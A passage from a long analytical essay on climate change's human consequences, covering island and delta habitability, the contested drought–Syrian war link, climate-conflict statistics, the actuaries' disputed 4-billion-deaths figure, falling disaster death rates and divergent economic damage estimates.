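Many of the islands have not shrunk. Paul Kench and his colleagues compared aerial photographs and satellite images of 101 islands in Tuvalu and found that their total area grew by 2.9 percent between 1971 and 2014, although about a quarter got smaller. Waves break up coral and shells and throw the pieces ashore, which can build an island up as the sea rises. But a 2016 study found that five uninhabited reef islands in the Solomon Islands had disappeared since the mid-twentieth century. Dying reefs may eventually supply less sediment, so islands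 that have grown may not keep growing.

Islands could also become hard to live on long before they disappear, because their fresh water is vulnerable. Rain soaks into the ground and floats on the denser seawater below. In the simplest model:

depth of fresh water below sea level ≈ 40 × height of the water table above sea level

A water table 25 centimetres above the sea can hold back seawater to a depth of about 10 metres. When waves wash over the island, salt water soaks down and can spoil wells for months or years. In 2018 a team led by Curt Storlazzi of the US Geological Survey studied an island in the Marshalls and forecast that, with high emissions, yearly flooding would make most atolls uninhabitable by mid-century. But the team assumed that people would depend on groundwater. Tuvaluans mostly drink rainwater from tanks, and desalination works as long as someone pays for the fuel and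 repairs. Those sources can still fall short, and during a drought in 2011 Tuvalu had to ask for emergency water from abroad.

Tuvalu is preparing for its people either to stay or to leave. It has raised new land beside its capital, high enough to stay above the sea for the rest of this century. Under a treaty that took effect in 2024, Australia offers permanent residence to 280 Tuvaluans a year, chosen by ballot. More than four fifths of the population entered the first ballot in 2025, counting applicants' families. Australia also recognises under the treaty that Tuvalu will remain a state despite sea-level rise. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before it makes security deals with other countries.

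At 280 a year, 5,600 people could leave in two decades, more than half the present population. But applicants don't have to show that the sea is driving them out, and many want better jobs, schools and hospitals. Some will come back. Counting them all as climate refugees would repeat Myers's mistake of treating several causes as one.

### Asia's sinking cities

In the deltas of East and Southeast Asia, the ground is often sinking faster than the sea is rising, because cities pump out groundwater and the clay beneath them compacts. A 2021 study led by Robert Nicholls found that the average coastal resident experienced a sea-level rise of 8 to 10 millimetres a year relative to the land, three to four times the rise of the ocean itself, because so many people live in places that are sinking.

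Parts of northern Jakarta have sunk by as much as 4 metres since the 1970s, and the streets behind some of the city's sea walls are now below sea level. Indonesia is building a new capital on Borneo partly for this reason. Yet the UN now ranks Jakarta as the world's largest city, with about 42 million people in its urban area. As in Shenzhen, people have moved there for work despite the flood risk.

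The Mekong delta in Vietnam, home to about 17 million people, is on average only 80 centimetres above sea level. It sinks by roughly a centimetre a year, and upstream dams and sand mining have reduced the sediment that used to rebuild it. If nothing changes, the delta will lose about 30 of its 80 centimetres of elevation by 2046, two thirds of that to sinking. Dikes can keep much of the land dry, but salt is harder to keep out of the rivers that water the rice. Around a million more people left the delta than arrived in the decade before Vietnam's 2019 census, mainly for factory work in and around Ho Chi Minh City, which is also low and sinking.

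Cities can slow their sinking much faster than the world can slow sea-level rise. Parts of Tokyo had dropped by more than 4 metres before limits on groundwater pumping nearly stopped the sinking in the 1970s. Shanghai also restricted its wells and injected water back into the ground, which cut its sinking from about 10 centimetres a year to less than one. Neither city regained the height it had lost, so both still depend on walls and pumps, and a typhoon that breached the walls could flood hundreds of thousands of homes in a night.

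Roughly a third of Jakarta's residents still have no piped water, and many households and businesses pump groundwater from their own wells, which makes the land sink. A district that sinks by 3 centimetres a year will drop 60 centimetres by 2046, more than five times the expected rise in sea level. Supplying those districts with piped water would protect them far more over these two decades than any cut in global emissions.

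## Syria's drought and the claim that climate change breaks states

Droughts and failed harvests do far more harm when they also bring down a government, and many people believe this has already happened in Syria. Barack Obama said that drought linked to climate change "helped fuel the early unrest" before the civil war that began in 2011. Al Gore went further and called climate change the underlying story of the war. If they were right, Syria would be an early example of warming leaving people without a working state, one of the conditions in the strict reading.

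The best-known evidence is a 2015 paper by the climate scientist Colin Kelley and four colleagues. They argued that greenhouse gases had made a severe drought in the region more than twice as likely. In their account, farming then collapsed in Syria's northeast, as many as 1.5 million people moved to the cities, and the newcomers worsened the unemployment and overcrowding that fed the uprising.

Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, checked each link and rejected nearly all of the argument.

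| | Kelley and colleagues | Selby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Area studied | The "Fertile Crescent", covering all or part of 15 countries | Mainly northeast Syria |
| Effect of warming on the drought | More than doubled its likelihood | No clear evidence of any |
| People who moved | Up to 1.5 million | 40,000 to 60,000 families |
| Drought migrants' share of urban growth, 2003–2010 | About half (implied) | 4 to 12 percent |
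| Syrians' own accounts | One displaced farmer | 32 interviews with refugees |

### Did warming cause the drought?

Both sides agree that the northeast had a severe drought. In the 2007/08 rainy season, Qamishli got a quarter of its usual rain and Deir ez-Zor about an eighth. The seasons before and after were dry but not exceptional. Most of western Syria, including Aleppo, Damascus and Homs, had more rain than average over the three years.

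Kelley's team found that the region had been drying since 1931. But only five of their 25 weather stations showed significant drying, even by a lenient test, and before 1999 the regional trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. Selby and colleagues concluded that a single dry decade had produced most of the drying trend.

Tree rings give Kelley's side better support because they show how much rainfall varied naturally over many centuries. In *Climate Change in the Levant*, Kelley (2016) describes a study led by Ben Cook of NASA, which found that human influence very likely caused the recent drying. In *Climate War in the Middle East?*, Ide (2018) reviews the whole dispute and calls the link between warming and the drought plausible but not proven.

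Even if Kelley's estimate is right, it doesn't show that warming caused this drought. If warming doubled the likelihood, half of all such droughts would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell whether this was one of them.

### The harvest and the people who left

Syria's wheat harvest fell by 47 percent in 2008, and by 59 percent in Hasakah, the worst-hit province, according to Selby (2018), in *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War, Part II*. But the harvest was back near its long-term trend in 2009. Eklund, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Societal drought vulnerability and the Syrian climate-conflict nexus*, also found a fast recovery in satellite images of the fields.

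Drought was one of several problems. Hasakah's farmers irrigated most of their wheat, but the irrigated harvest also fell steeply after a late frost damaged the crop. In May 2008 the government ended fuel subsidies, and fuel prices rose by 342 percent overnight. A year later it ended fertiliser subsidies, and fertiliser prices rose by 200 to 450 percent.

Adrien Detges, of the German think tank adelphi, objected that such policies may have made the drought more harmful. A farmer who can no longer afford diesel for the irrigation pump depends more on rain. He is right that the causes can reinforce each other, but that makes it hard to say how much of the damage the drought caused.

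The figure of 1.5 million migrants has a much weaker basis. It came from one news report that quoted one Syrian official. The UN had estimated that the drought affected 1.3 million people, and Selby and colleagues suspect the official also meant people affected. If so, people confused exposure with displacement, as newspapers did with the figure of 1.2 billion.

Ide converts the UN's count of families into roughly 332,000 to 539,000 people, and thinks more may have left by early 2011. That would still be only about a tenth of the growth in Syria's urban population between 2003 and 2010. About 1.5 million Iraqi refugees arrived in the same period. Kelley and his colleagues, replying to their critics, cited a UN document for a figure of 300,000 displaced families, but Ide did not find that figure in it.

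### Did the migrants start the uprising?

Mass protests began in March 2011 in Dara'a, a southern town where rainfall had been close to average, though some accounts described it as crippled by drought. Local leaders gave the president's envoy 13 demands, including political freedoms, the removal of the governor and cheaper fuel, but none about drought or migrants.

Christiane Fröhlich, who worked with Selby, interviewed Syrian refugees in Jordan who had been farmers or farm workers. She heard in only one of 32 interviews that migrants from the northeast had taken part in the early unrest. Other interviewees remembered the migrants going home as soon as the trouble started.

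Peter Gleick, an American water researcher whose work Selby had also criticised, replied that so few interviews had no scientific validity. That is too harsh, since Kelley's paper quoted only one farmer. But the interviews don't rule out that migrants put pressure on schools and jobs without protesting, or that some later joined armed groups. Ide found that nobody had tested whether armed groups recruited them. Francesca de Châtel, who did fieldwork in Syria, thought the government's poor response to the rural crisis had helped trigger the protests.

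### How the authors answered

Kelley and his colleagues replied that they had called climate only "one of many contributing factors" and that nothing in the critique refuted this, as Geographical Imaginations' *Climate change and the war in the Syria* reports. Selby's team had already pointed out that nobody can refute a claim that something contributed to a war by an unspecified amount.

Cane, Seager and colleagues, who wrote the paper, had also been inconsistent about how much the drought mattered. Their 2015 article in Fortune repeated a statement that it was "impossible to know" whether the drought was a primary or substantial factor. Yet Richard Seager had told Scientific American, in *Climate Change Hastened Syria's Civil War*, that it was "one important factor that initiated the social unraveling".

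In *A comment on "climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited"*, Hendrix (2017) found Kelley's case that climate change influenced the drought convincing, but not the claim that the drought led to war. He noted that the same drought hit Jordan, Lebanon and Cyprus, which had no war. Drought alone was therefore not enough to cause one, though it could have raised the risk in a country as badly governed as Syria.

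A chain of causes is less likely than any single link. If four links are independent and each has a 70 percent chance of being real, the whole chain has a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴). In Syria, the last link is the weakest. Warming probably worsened a drought that drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes, but there is little evidence that those people helped start the war.

### Heat and violence across many countries

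Statistical studies can show whether heat makes conflict more likely in general, even if they can't explain any particular war. The economists Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined the results of dozens of studies in 2013. The best of these compare each place with itself in hotter and cooler years:

conflict = β × climate + fixed features of the place + conditions common to that year + chance

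The second term accounts for things that rarely change, such as borders and mountains. The third accounts for shocks that affect everyone, such as a jump in the oil price. β measures any remaining relationship between climate and conflict.

*New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2013 analysis, conflict between groups rose by 10 percent and violence between individuals by 3 percent for each standard deviation of extra heat. A standard deviation is roughly an ordinary swing from one year to another.

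Buhaug and colleagues (2014), in *One effect to rule them all?*, called the evidence "mixed and inconclusive". One of their objections was that the 2013 analysis treated its studies as independent, although many used data from the same African countries and years. If n studies are equally precise and each pair has a correlation of r, the uncertainty of their average is:

uncertainty of one study × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

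The average of 21 independent studies has a margin of error 0.22 times that of a single study. If every pair of studies had a correlation of 0.6, the value the critics estimated in one case, the figure would be 0.79, making the margin more than three times as wide as for independent studies.

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, accused the critics of misclassifying studies and making statistical errors. Buhaug and Vestby (2014), in *Climate and conflict*, admitted a minor coding error but stood by their main objection. The economists have since repeated their analysis with far more studies and, in a published survey, reported smaller but still highly significant effects. The link is therefore probably real, but the first estimate was too high.

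The original estimate implies that conflict between groups would rise by roughly 15 percent by 2046. This assumes that long-term warming increases by about another 0.6°C, which is probable, and that a standard deviation is 0.4°C, a reasonable figure for many African countries. It also assumes that people react to lasting warmth as they do to one hot year, though they may adapt to it or find it harder to bear.

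Wealth could reduce the effect. *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) found that higher national income greatly weakened the link between climate and conflict in Africa from 1989 to 2019. But war also makes countries poorer. *Climate Change, Conflict, and the Risk of Economic Collapse in Africa* (Ferguson, Burke and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this feedback accounts for about 82 percent of the additional conflict risk it projects. The result is worrying, but it assumes that past relationships will hold in a hotter climate, and peace or steady growth could interrupt the feedback.

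### What eleven experts concluded

Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, looked for points on which opposing researchers could agree. They chose 11 leading scholars in political science, economics, geography and environmental science. The panel included Burke and Buhaug, whom New Security Beat counts among the most vocal of the earlier opponents. Each expert gave an interview of six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. The study covered only organised armed conflict within countries.

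By the experts' best estimates, climate influenced between 3 and 20 percent of conflict risk over the past century. Climate here includes natural droughts and El Niños as well as human-caused warming, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of greenhouse gases.

| Period or warming | Average estimate of a substantial increase in conflict risk |
|---|---|
| To date | 5% of conflicts |
| About 2°C | 13% probability |
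| About 4°C | 26% probability |

The experts disagreed most about 4°C of warming, where their estimates ranged from 10 to 50 percent. They assumed that societies would stay as they are now, so the later figures do not allow for countries becoming richer or poorer, or better or worse governed. The 13 percent figure is the chance that climate will substantially raise the risk of conflict, not the share of states that will collapse. Even if the risk rises, conflict might still not break out.

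Of 16 causes, the panel ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and recent war as especially influential. They ranked climate low and were less certain about its influence than about that of any other cause. They estimated a 67 percent chance that investment in peace and development could reduce the climate-related risk seen so far, and a 57 percent chance that it could do so at 4°C of warming.

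A structured survey can show what experts believe, but it can't make up for missing data. But later work has supported their ranking. *Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change with machine learning* used worldwide data from 2000 to 2015 and found that stable background conditions mattered more than unusual weather. *Climate, peace, and conflict*, a 2025 review, finds that recent climate change usually acts together with existing grievances and political tensions.

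### Pakistan's floods of 2022

Pakistan had many of the weaknesses on the panel's list when record monsoon rain flooded it in the summer of 2022. It was poor, militants were active in the northwest, and parliament had removed Prime Minister Imran Khan that April. The floods affected about 33 million people, drove roughly 8 million from their homes and killed more than 1,700. The government, the World Bank and other agencies estimated the damage and economic losses at $30 billion. World Weather Attribution found that warming had probably made the heaviest rain more intense.

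The state did not break down. The army and provincial authorities organised rescues and relief camps. The government used its existing welfare register of poor families to send 25,000 rupees, a little over $100, to each of more than 2.5 million households. Wheat imports and markets kept most of the country supplied with food. In 2023 the International Monetary Fund approved a $3 billion loan that helped Pakistan avoid default. The country held an election in February 2024, though Khan was in prison and his party disputed the result.

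Water stood in parts of Sindh for months, malaria cases rose at least fourfold, and annual inflation reached 38 percent in May 2023. This fits the loose reading well, since millions of people became poorer and sicker while their government kept functioning.

Pakistan also has the best example of a disaster helping to break up a state. After the cyclone of 1970, anger at the slow relief effort strengthened the independence movement in what was then East Pakistan. The movement's party won the national election weeks later, the army refused to let it govern, and the war that followed created Bangladesh. But the east had resented rule by West Pakistan for two decades, and the generals could have accepted the election result. The flood of 2022 did not coincide with a similar dispute over the right to rule.

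### How many people live without a working state

The International Committee of the Red Cross estimated in 2025 that 204 million people lived in areas that armed groups controlled or contested, about 2.5 percent of humanity and around 30 million more than in 2021. This figure is a reasonable measure of state breakdown, though some armed groups run courts and clinics, and some governments in full control of their territory provide neither.

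Many more people live near fighting. Save the Children, using data from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, estimated that 520 million children, more than one in five, lived in conflict zones in 2024. The estimate includes any child living within 50 kilometres of a deadly clash, so it measures exposure, and many of those children still go to school.

War has become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946 and about twice as many as in 2010. Organised violence killed around 160,000 people that year, about half as many as in 2022, when the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine were at their worst.

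Warming can explain only a small part of this increase. The world warmed by about 0.4°C between 2010 and 2024. By the 2013 estimate, that would raise conflict between groups by about a tenth, but the number of conflicts doubled. Larger causes include the spread of Islamic State's affiliates, foreign governments sending troops and weapons into civil wars, and the return of fighting in countries where earlier wars had left disputes unresolved.

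### The Sahel to 2046

The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, is where climate change is most likely to make a broken state harder to repair. Jihadists have spread through Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2012, and soldiers have seized power there five times since 2020. Burkina Faso's government has lost control of perhaps half or more of its territory. In late 2025, jihadists blockaded fuel supplies to Mali's capital, Bamako.

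The immediate trigger for this collapse was the fall of Libya's government in 2011, which sent fighters and weapons south. Drought did not start it, as rainfall had partly recovered from the disastrous 1970s and 1980s by the time the fighting began. In Darfur, in western Sudan, commentators called the war of 2003 the first climate war, but Selby and colleagues cite research showing that drought neither accompanied nor directly preceded it. Ide is less dismissive of a climate link, because plentiful rain in some areas and drought in others may have worsened grievances.

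Drought has helped bring down governments in the region. In 1974 soldiers in Niger overthrew the president after a famine, accusing officials of misusing food aid. But the army, ministries and borders survived, so the coup changed the government without breaking the state.

The three countries have about 75 million people and will probably have around 120 million by 2046. More heat and heavier floods are very likely, though climate models differ on whether the region as a whole will get more or less rain. Harvest losses and disputes between farmers and herders will help armed groups recruit. At least one of the three governments will more likely than not be overthrown in that time, but judging by the recent record, that would be true even without further warming.

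### The Middle East to 2046

Matange (2025), in *Syria's Silent War*, reports that the winter of 2024–25 was Syria's driest on record and brought its worst drought in 36 years. Esper (2026), in *Syria on the Brink of Water Scarcity*, thinks the worsening drought is no longer a seasonal crisis. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for more than 15 years after the drought of 2007–09. He lost power to an armed offensive in December 2024, before the dry winter had done most of its damage.

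Iraq has had clearer cases of water shortages causing unrest. In the summer of 2018, salty and polluted water sent at least 118,000 people in Basra to hospital, and protesters set fire to government and party offices. The rivers were carrying less water, partly because of dams upstream, but officials had also neglected the city's treatment plants for years. The unrest contributed to the prime minister losing his job, but the Iraqi state survived.

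Similar crises will probably become more common. Iraq and Syria depend on rivers that rise mainly in Turkey and Iran, and farmers across the region have pumped out much of the groundwater that once got them through dry years. In November 2025 Iran's president warned that people might have to leave Tehran if it did not rain. The Gulf monarchies can desalinate seawater, but the plants are vulnerable in a war. Yemen is too poor and war-torn to build enough of them.

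War is still a greater danger to the region's states than drought, as the fighting that closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 showed. Severe drought is most likely to bring down a government that is already losing a war or cannot pay its soldiers.

Even if every state in North Africa, the Sahel and the Middle East broke down in 2046, from Mauritania to Iran, only about 900 million people would be affected, roughly a tenth of humanity. Adding all of Pakistan and Nigeria would raise the share to about a sixth.

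## The actuaries' report: billions of deaths and half of world output

Since January 2025, journalists and campaigners have cited a report by British actuaries for a toll of more than 4 billion deaths from climate change. Actuaries calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, so the figure seemed to be a sober professional estimate.

*Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) and the University of Exeter, argues that governments accept climate risks that no regulator would allow in finance. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years, while the carbon budgets behind many net-zero plans offer little better than an even chance of meeting their temperature goals.

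The authors' main tool is a risk matrix, which rates how bad an outcome would be on one scale and how likely it is on another. They define five levels of severity, separately for the economy, deaths, the climate, nature and society. Three of those columns look like this:

| Rating | Loss of GDP | Deaths | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1% or more | Over 80 million | Below 1.5°C by 2050 |
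| Severe | 5% or more | Over 400 million | Limited to 1.5°C by 2050, after an overshoot |
| Decimation | 10% or more | Over 800 million | Limited to 2°C by 2050 |
| Catastrophic | 25% or more | Over 2 billion | 2°C or more by 2050 |
| Extreme | 50% or more | Over 4 billion | 3°C or more by 2050 |

The entries in a row share only a rating. Trust and colleagues rate 3°C of warming by 2050 as an extreme change in the climate and the death of half of humanity as an extreme loss of life, but they did not calculate that one would cause the other. They left deaths out of their assessment because they found "very limited research" on how these risks could cause mass deaths.

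Reading across the table's "severe" row is misleading. The row lists 1.5°C beside 400 million deaths, but the world has nearly reached 1.5°C without a death toll anywhere near that. The report rated the present climate as severe and present mortality as limited. A month before it appeared, Trust (2024) explained in an article also titled *Planetary Solvency* that catastrophic warming would not immediately cause catastrophic mortality. His earlier version of the table had "> 2 billion deaths" in both top rows.

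### How a row became a forecast

The Guardian's *Global economy could face 50% loss in GDP between 2070 and 2090* said that with 3°C or more of warming by 2050 "there could be more than 4 billion deaths". Climate and Capital Media's *Global GDP could fall by 50% from climate risk shocks* dropped "could" from the claim about deaths and said such warming would likely trigger tipping points, "causing over 4 billion deaths". B2B News (2025), a New Zealand outlet, added that temperatures were "on track" to rise that far by 2050. Two decades earlier, newspapers had turned the Pentagon's scenario into a prediction in much the same way.

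The IFoA's one-page summary, *Planetary Solvency risks and recommendations*, made the mistake easy. It lists 2°C of warming, more than 2 billion deaths and a 25 percent loss of GDP together under "Catastrophic impacts". A reader who saw only that page would be unlikely to realize that these were separate thresholds.

Campaigners went further than the press, according to the geographer David Armstrong McKay's *Fact-Check* (2026) on climatetippingpoints.info. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, called the numbers a minimum and helped start a campaign named 4 Billion Dead. He also said that the court in a trial of activists had treated 4 billion deaths at 3°C as an agreed fact. But one of the report's authors told Armstrong McKay that the death figures were not based on any specific scientific analysis.

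Spratt, whose own 2050 scenario had become a misleading headline in 2019, also looked for the origin of the death figures. A colleague heard that they came from Kemp's *Climate Endgame*, but Kemp denied it and said he had made no forecast of deaths. *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?* (Spratt 2026) suggests that the report simply gave deaths the same percentages as GDP. GDP losses would be a poor guide to deaths, since American output fell by about 30 percent between 1929 and 1933 without a rise in the death rate.

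He also calculated that 4 billion deaths would average 80 million a year if the world takes 50 years to reach 3°C. About 62 million people now die each year from all causes. If the deaths occurred by 2050, the date in the table, they would average about 160 million a year.

In March 2026, Spratt complained in *4BD Launch Event* that nobody had issued a correction. The institute has since issued one in a note to IFoA's *Planetary Solvency*, telling readers to read the table down each column and not across. It compares the table to hospital triage, where a high fever and a failing organ can both count as critical even if neither causes the other. The institute also confirms that *Planetary Solvency* plotted no path for deaths because there was too little research.

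The correction covers the deaths but not the accompanying temperature, which the authors did treat as a forecast. They rated warming of 3°C or more before 2050 as "possible to likely", which on their scale means a probability of 40 to 90 percent. Based on the evidence from warming rates and climate models, the chance is well below 5 percent. Two years earlier, the institute's own authors had written that warming of 0.3°C a decade would bring 3°C by about 2080.

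Other researchers have tried to estimate deaths directly. Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt reviewed the literature and proposed that burning about 1,000 tonnes of fossil carbon causes one future premature death. Warming of 2°C corresponds to roughly a trillion tonnes of carbon:

1,000,000,000,000 tonnes ÷ 1,000 tonnes per death = 1 billion deaths

They spread these deaths over a century or so and gave a range of 300 million to 3 billion. Spratt scales the range up to between 450 million and 4.5 billion for 3°C, but warns that deaths may not rise in a straight line with warming. The rule is a guess at an order of magnitude. In 2021 the economist Daniel Bressler estimated a much smaller number, 83 million deaths by 2100 with very high emissions, but his model counted only deaths caused by temperature and left out famine, floods and war.

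### A century of disaster deaths

Deaths from natural disasters have fallen enormously. Gresser (2023), in *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century*, gives these averages, which include earthquakes:

| Period | Deaths a year | World population | Deaths a year per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 524,000 | 2 billion | 262 |
| 1970s | 99,000 | 4 billion | 25 |
| Early 2020s | 13,000 | 8 billion | 1.6 |

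The last row covers only a few quiet years, so it slightly overstates the fall. The figures come from EM-DAT, a disaster database at the University of Louvain in Belgium. According to EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), disasters killed 16,607 people in 2025, compared with an average of 57,429 a year from 2005 to 2024. Floods and storms killed about 9,100 people in 2025 and about 16,100 in an average year. A single event can cause most of a year's deaths. Our World in Data estimates that storms killed about 141,000 people in 2008, and 138,366 of them died in one cyclone in Myanmar.

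Droughts and floods in the early twentieth century sometimes killed millions in a year, usually through famine. Railways, relief grain and governments that answered to their people ended most such famines. The World Meteorological Organization counted more than 50,000 deaths a year from weather disasters in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 in the 2010s.

People became much less vulnerable to disasters, but the weather did not become safer. Gigafact (2021) credits better disaster management for the fall in deaths, and notes that recorded disasters rose fivefold in 50 years and economic losses sevenfold. Some of the rise in recorded disasters reflects better reporting, because in 1970 a flood in a remote province often went unrecorded.

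Giuseppe Formetta and Luc Feyen, of the European Commission's research centre, estimated in 2019 that the share of exposed people who die in floods, storms, droughts and other weather hazards had fallen by a factor of about 6.5 between the 1980s and 2007–2016. If the number of exposed people doubled over the same period, deaths would still fall by more than two thirds (2 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.31).

That improvement is not automatic. The IPCC found that between 2010 and 2020, floods, droughts and storms killed people in highly vulnerable regions at 15 times the rate in the least vulnerable ones. When a cyclone hit Myanmar in 2008, the military rulers had given people little warning, and they then obstructed foreign aid. Bangladesh, across the same bay, was already moving people into shelters before cyclones. In 2023, two neglected dams above the Libyan city of Derna burst in a storm and killed thousands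 of people overnight.

### Deaths the databases miss

EM-DAT's researchers warn that officials seldom report deaths from drought. They cite an estimate of 71,100 excess deaths in Somalia during the drought and food crisis that began in 2021. The database also misses most heatwave deaths.

Rich countries undercount deaths too. Officials attributed 31 deaths to the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, but a study in the medical journal *JAMA* estimated about 440 excess deaths, many of them probably due to smoke and interrupted medical care. Rachel Young and Solomon Hsiang found an even larger gap for American hurricanes and tropical storms. The average storm has an official toll of 24 deaths, but they estimated that it leads to 7,000 to 11,000 early deaths over the following 15 years, perhaps because families lose savings and local governments cut services. The exact number is uncertain because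 they had to separate a small rise in deaths from many other trends.

Wildfire smoke reaches far more people than the flames do. Spratt cites the Lancet Countdown's estimate that the smoke killed a record 154,000 people in 2024.

Adding deaths from heat, smoke and the delayed effects of storms, along with unreported drought deaths, might bring the world total to one or two million a year, about 2 to 3 percent of all deaths. Some of these deaths would occur even without warming. At that rate it would take 40 to 80 years to reach 80 million, the threshold for the mildest row in the actuaries' table.

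### How to lose half the world's output

The report's other famous figure, a 50 percent loss of GDP between 2070 and 2090, has more support. It comes from *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, which Trust and others wrote for the institute in 2023, and from a method called reverse stress testing.

In a reverse stress test, a company assumes it has gone bankrupt and works out what could have caused it, whereas in an ordinary stress test it assumes an event, such as a crash in share prices, and estimates the effects. For example, an insurer with $10 billion in capital might find that two $6 billion hurricanes in one season would bankrupt it. Its managers can then decide whether to accept that risk.

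Applied to the climate, the method starts with the ruin of the world economy. The authors assumed that all output would disappear at 4°C, 5°C or 6°C of warming, and drew an S-shaped curve from today's small losses up to that point. A standard curve of this kind is:

share of output lost = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (T − m)))

Here T is the warming, m is the warming at which half of output is lost, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 2 and m is 3°C, the loss at 3°C is 50 percent by definition. Lowering m to 2.5°C raises that loss to 73 percent, and raising m to 3.5°C reduces it to 27 percent. The authors' own curves vary about as much, with a loss at 3°C of around 80 percent if ruin comes at 4°C and around 30 percent if it comes at 6°C.

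The actuaries assumed about 0.3°C of warming a decade to turn temperatures into dates. The result depends almost entirely on the temperature at which they assumed ruin, and their evidence for that temperature was weak. They wrote that insurance leaders expected most assets to be uninsurable at 4°C, and that without insurance "we will no longer have an economy". Spratt traced the footnote to a remark about basements in New York and Mumbai by Thomas Buberl, the head of the French insurer AXA.

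Reverse stress testing is a good way to decide what to guard against, but it can't show that ruin will happen. Trust nevertheless said in the IFoA (2025) press release that the method "shows a 50% GDP contraction" unless the world changes course.

The earliest of these dates is 24 years after 2046. Like the crop losses, such losses are usually measured against a world without further warming, so this one may be smaller than it sounds. If output would otherwise grow by 2.5 percent a year, it would be nearly four times today's level by 2080, and half of that would still be almost twice today's. But "contraction" suggests a fall from the present level, which would be far worse.

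The same team makes a bolder claim about the nearer future in Global Tipping Points' *Planetary Solvency Dashboard*, which rates a GDP loss of more than 25 percent by 2050 as "possible" (40 to 60 percent likely). In support, the dashboard cites an estimate of a 19 percent loss by mid-century from a paper that *Nature* later retracted.

### Why economists' estimates differ so much

Trust and colleagues report estimates of the damage by 2100 that range from 2 to 63 percent of world output. The lowest is from William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz, Marshall Burke and Vincent Tanutama, and Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig all used records of past weather and output but got very different results.

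| Economists | Method | Loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus and Boyer | Add up losses in the sectors most exposed to weather | 2% at 3°C |
| Kalkuhl and Wenz | Estimate how heat changes the level of regional output | 10% if the energy transition fails |
| Bilal and Känzig | Link output to swings in the whole world's temperature | 44% at 3°C |
| Burke and Tanutama | Estimate how heat changes the growth of output | 63% if the energy transition fails |

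Heat does far more damage over time if it lowers the growth of output than if it lowers only the level. Suppose a hotter climate makes workers and crops 1 percent less productive. If growth continues at its old rate, output in 50 years is 1 percent lower than it would have been. If the heat instead slows growth enough to take a further 1 percent off output every year, the loss after 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. A few decades of data are not enough to settle which is right, because economies often recover slowly from a bad year.

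Bilal and Känzig got a large figure for another reason, because they used global temperature instead of each country's own. A hot year in one country may be due to local weather, but a hot year for the whole planet brings more storms, droughts and heatwaves in many places at once. However, the world has had only one temperature history, so their sample is small and other global shocks can distort their estimate.

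### The retracted *Nature* paper

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute published the estimate that the dashboard relied on. They used four decades of data from more than 1,600 regions and allowed the effects of heat and rain to last up to about ten years. They concluded that past and near-future emissions had already committed the world to incomes 19 percent lower by 2049 than without climate change, with a range of 11 to 29 percent. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and regulators, built its new scenarios on their work.

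Critics including Hsiang then found that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, where the data contained implausible swings in regional output. When the critics removed Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2100 with very high emissions fell from 62 to 23 percent. Another critic objected that neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so the paper had understated the uncertainty by treating them as more independent than they were.

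Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data and changed their method. Their revised estimate of the mid-century loss was 17 percent, with a range of 6 to 31 percent. They agreed that the changes were too large for a correction, and *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. Warming could still damage the economy, but a loss of a quarter of world output by 2050 is now near the top of the range, which leaves little support for giving it an even chance.

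Even a 17 percent loss would probably leave the average person richer than today. If output would otherwise grow by 2.5 percent a year, it would be 64 percent higher in 2046. Cutting output by 17 percent would reduce that gain to 36 percent, or about 19 percent per person after population growth. Despite the average gain, hot, poor countries would suffer large losses, and a fall in income there can cause deaths.

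### The case that the models are too optimistic

Trust and colleagues have a strong argument against the lowest estimates. The calculation behind the 2 percent figure assumes that climate change will hardly affect 87 percent of the economy, largely because people there work indoors. But floods, blackouts and wars disrupt indoor work too. Even Kotz's team left out sea-level rise, tipping points, conflict and effects on health. Trust and colleagues compare such omissions to assessing the Titanic's collision with an iceberg without considering that the ship could sink.

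These omissions have produced odd results in finance. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* collected disclosures from large British investors, one of which showed better returns if the world warmed by more than 3°C than if it moved to clean energy in an orderly way. The investor's model counted the costs of the energy transition but few of the costs of warming. IFoA's *Underestimates in global warming pose greater climate and financial risks* compares such models with those that failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis.

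But showing that a model leaves something out does not show how large the missing part is. Trust and colleagues recommend starting with the highest published estimate and lowering it only when evidence shows it is too high. That is reasonable for deciding how much protection to buy but bad for forecasting, because the highest of many estimates is often high partly by mistake, as happened with the data from Uzbekistan.

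### Insurance in Florida, California and Australia

Home insurance is one of the first ways people in rich countries pay for a higher risk of disaster, because each year insurers can raise prices or leave. The insurance broker Gallagher Re estimated that weather disasters cost $277 billion in 2025, a quarter less than the ten-year average (Yale Climate Connections, 2026). Insurance covered 45 percent of that cost, but it usually covers very little in poor countries.

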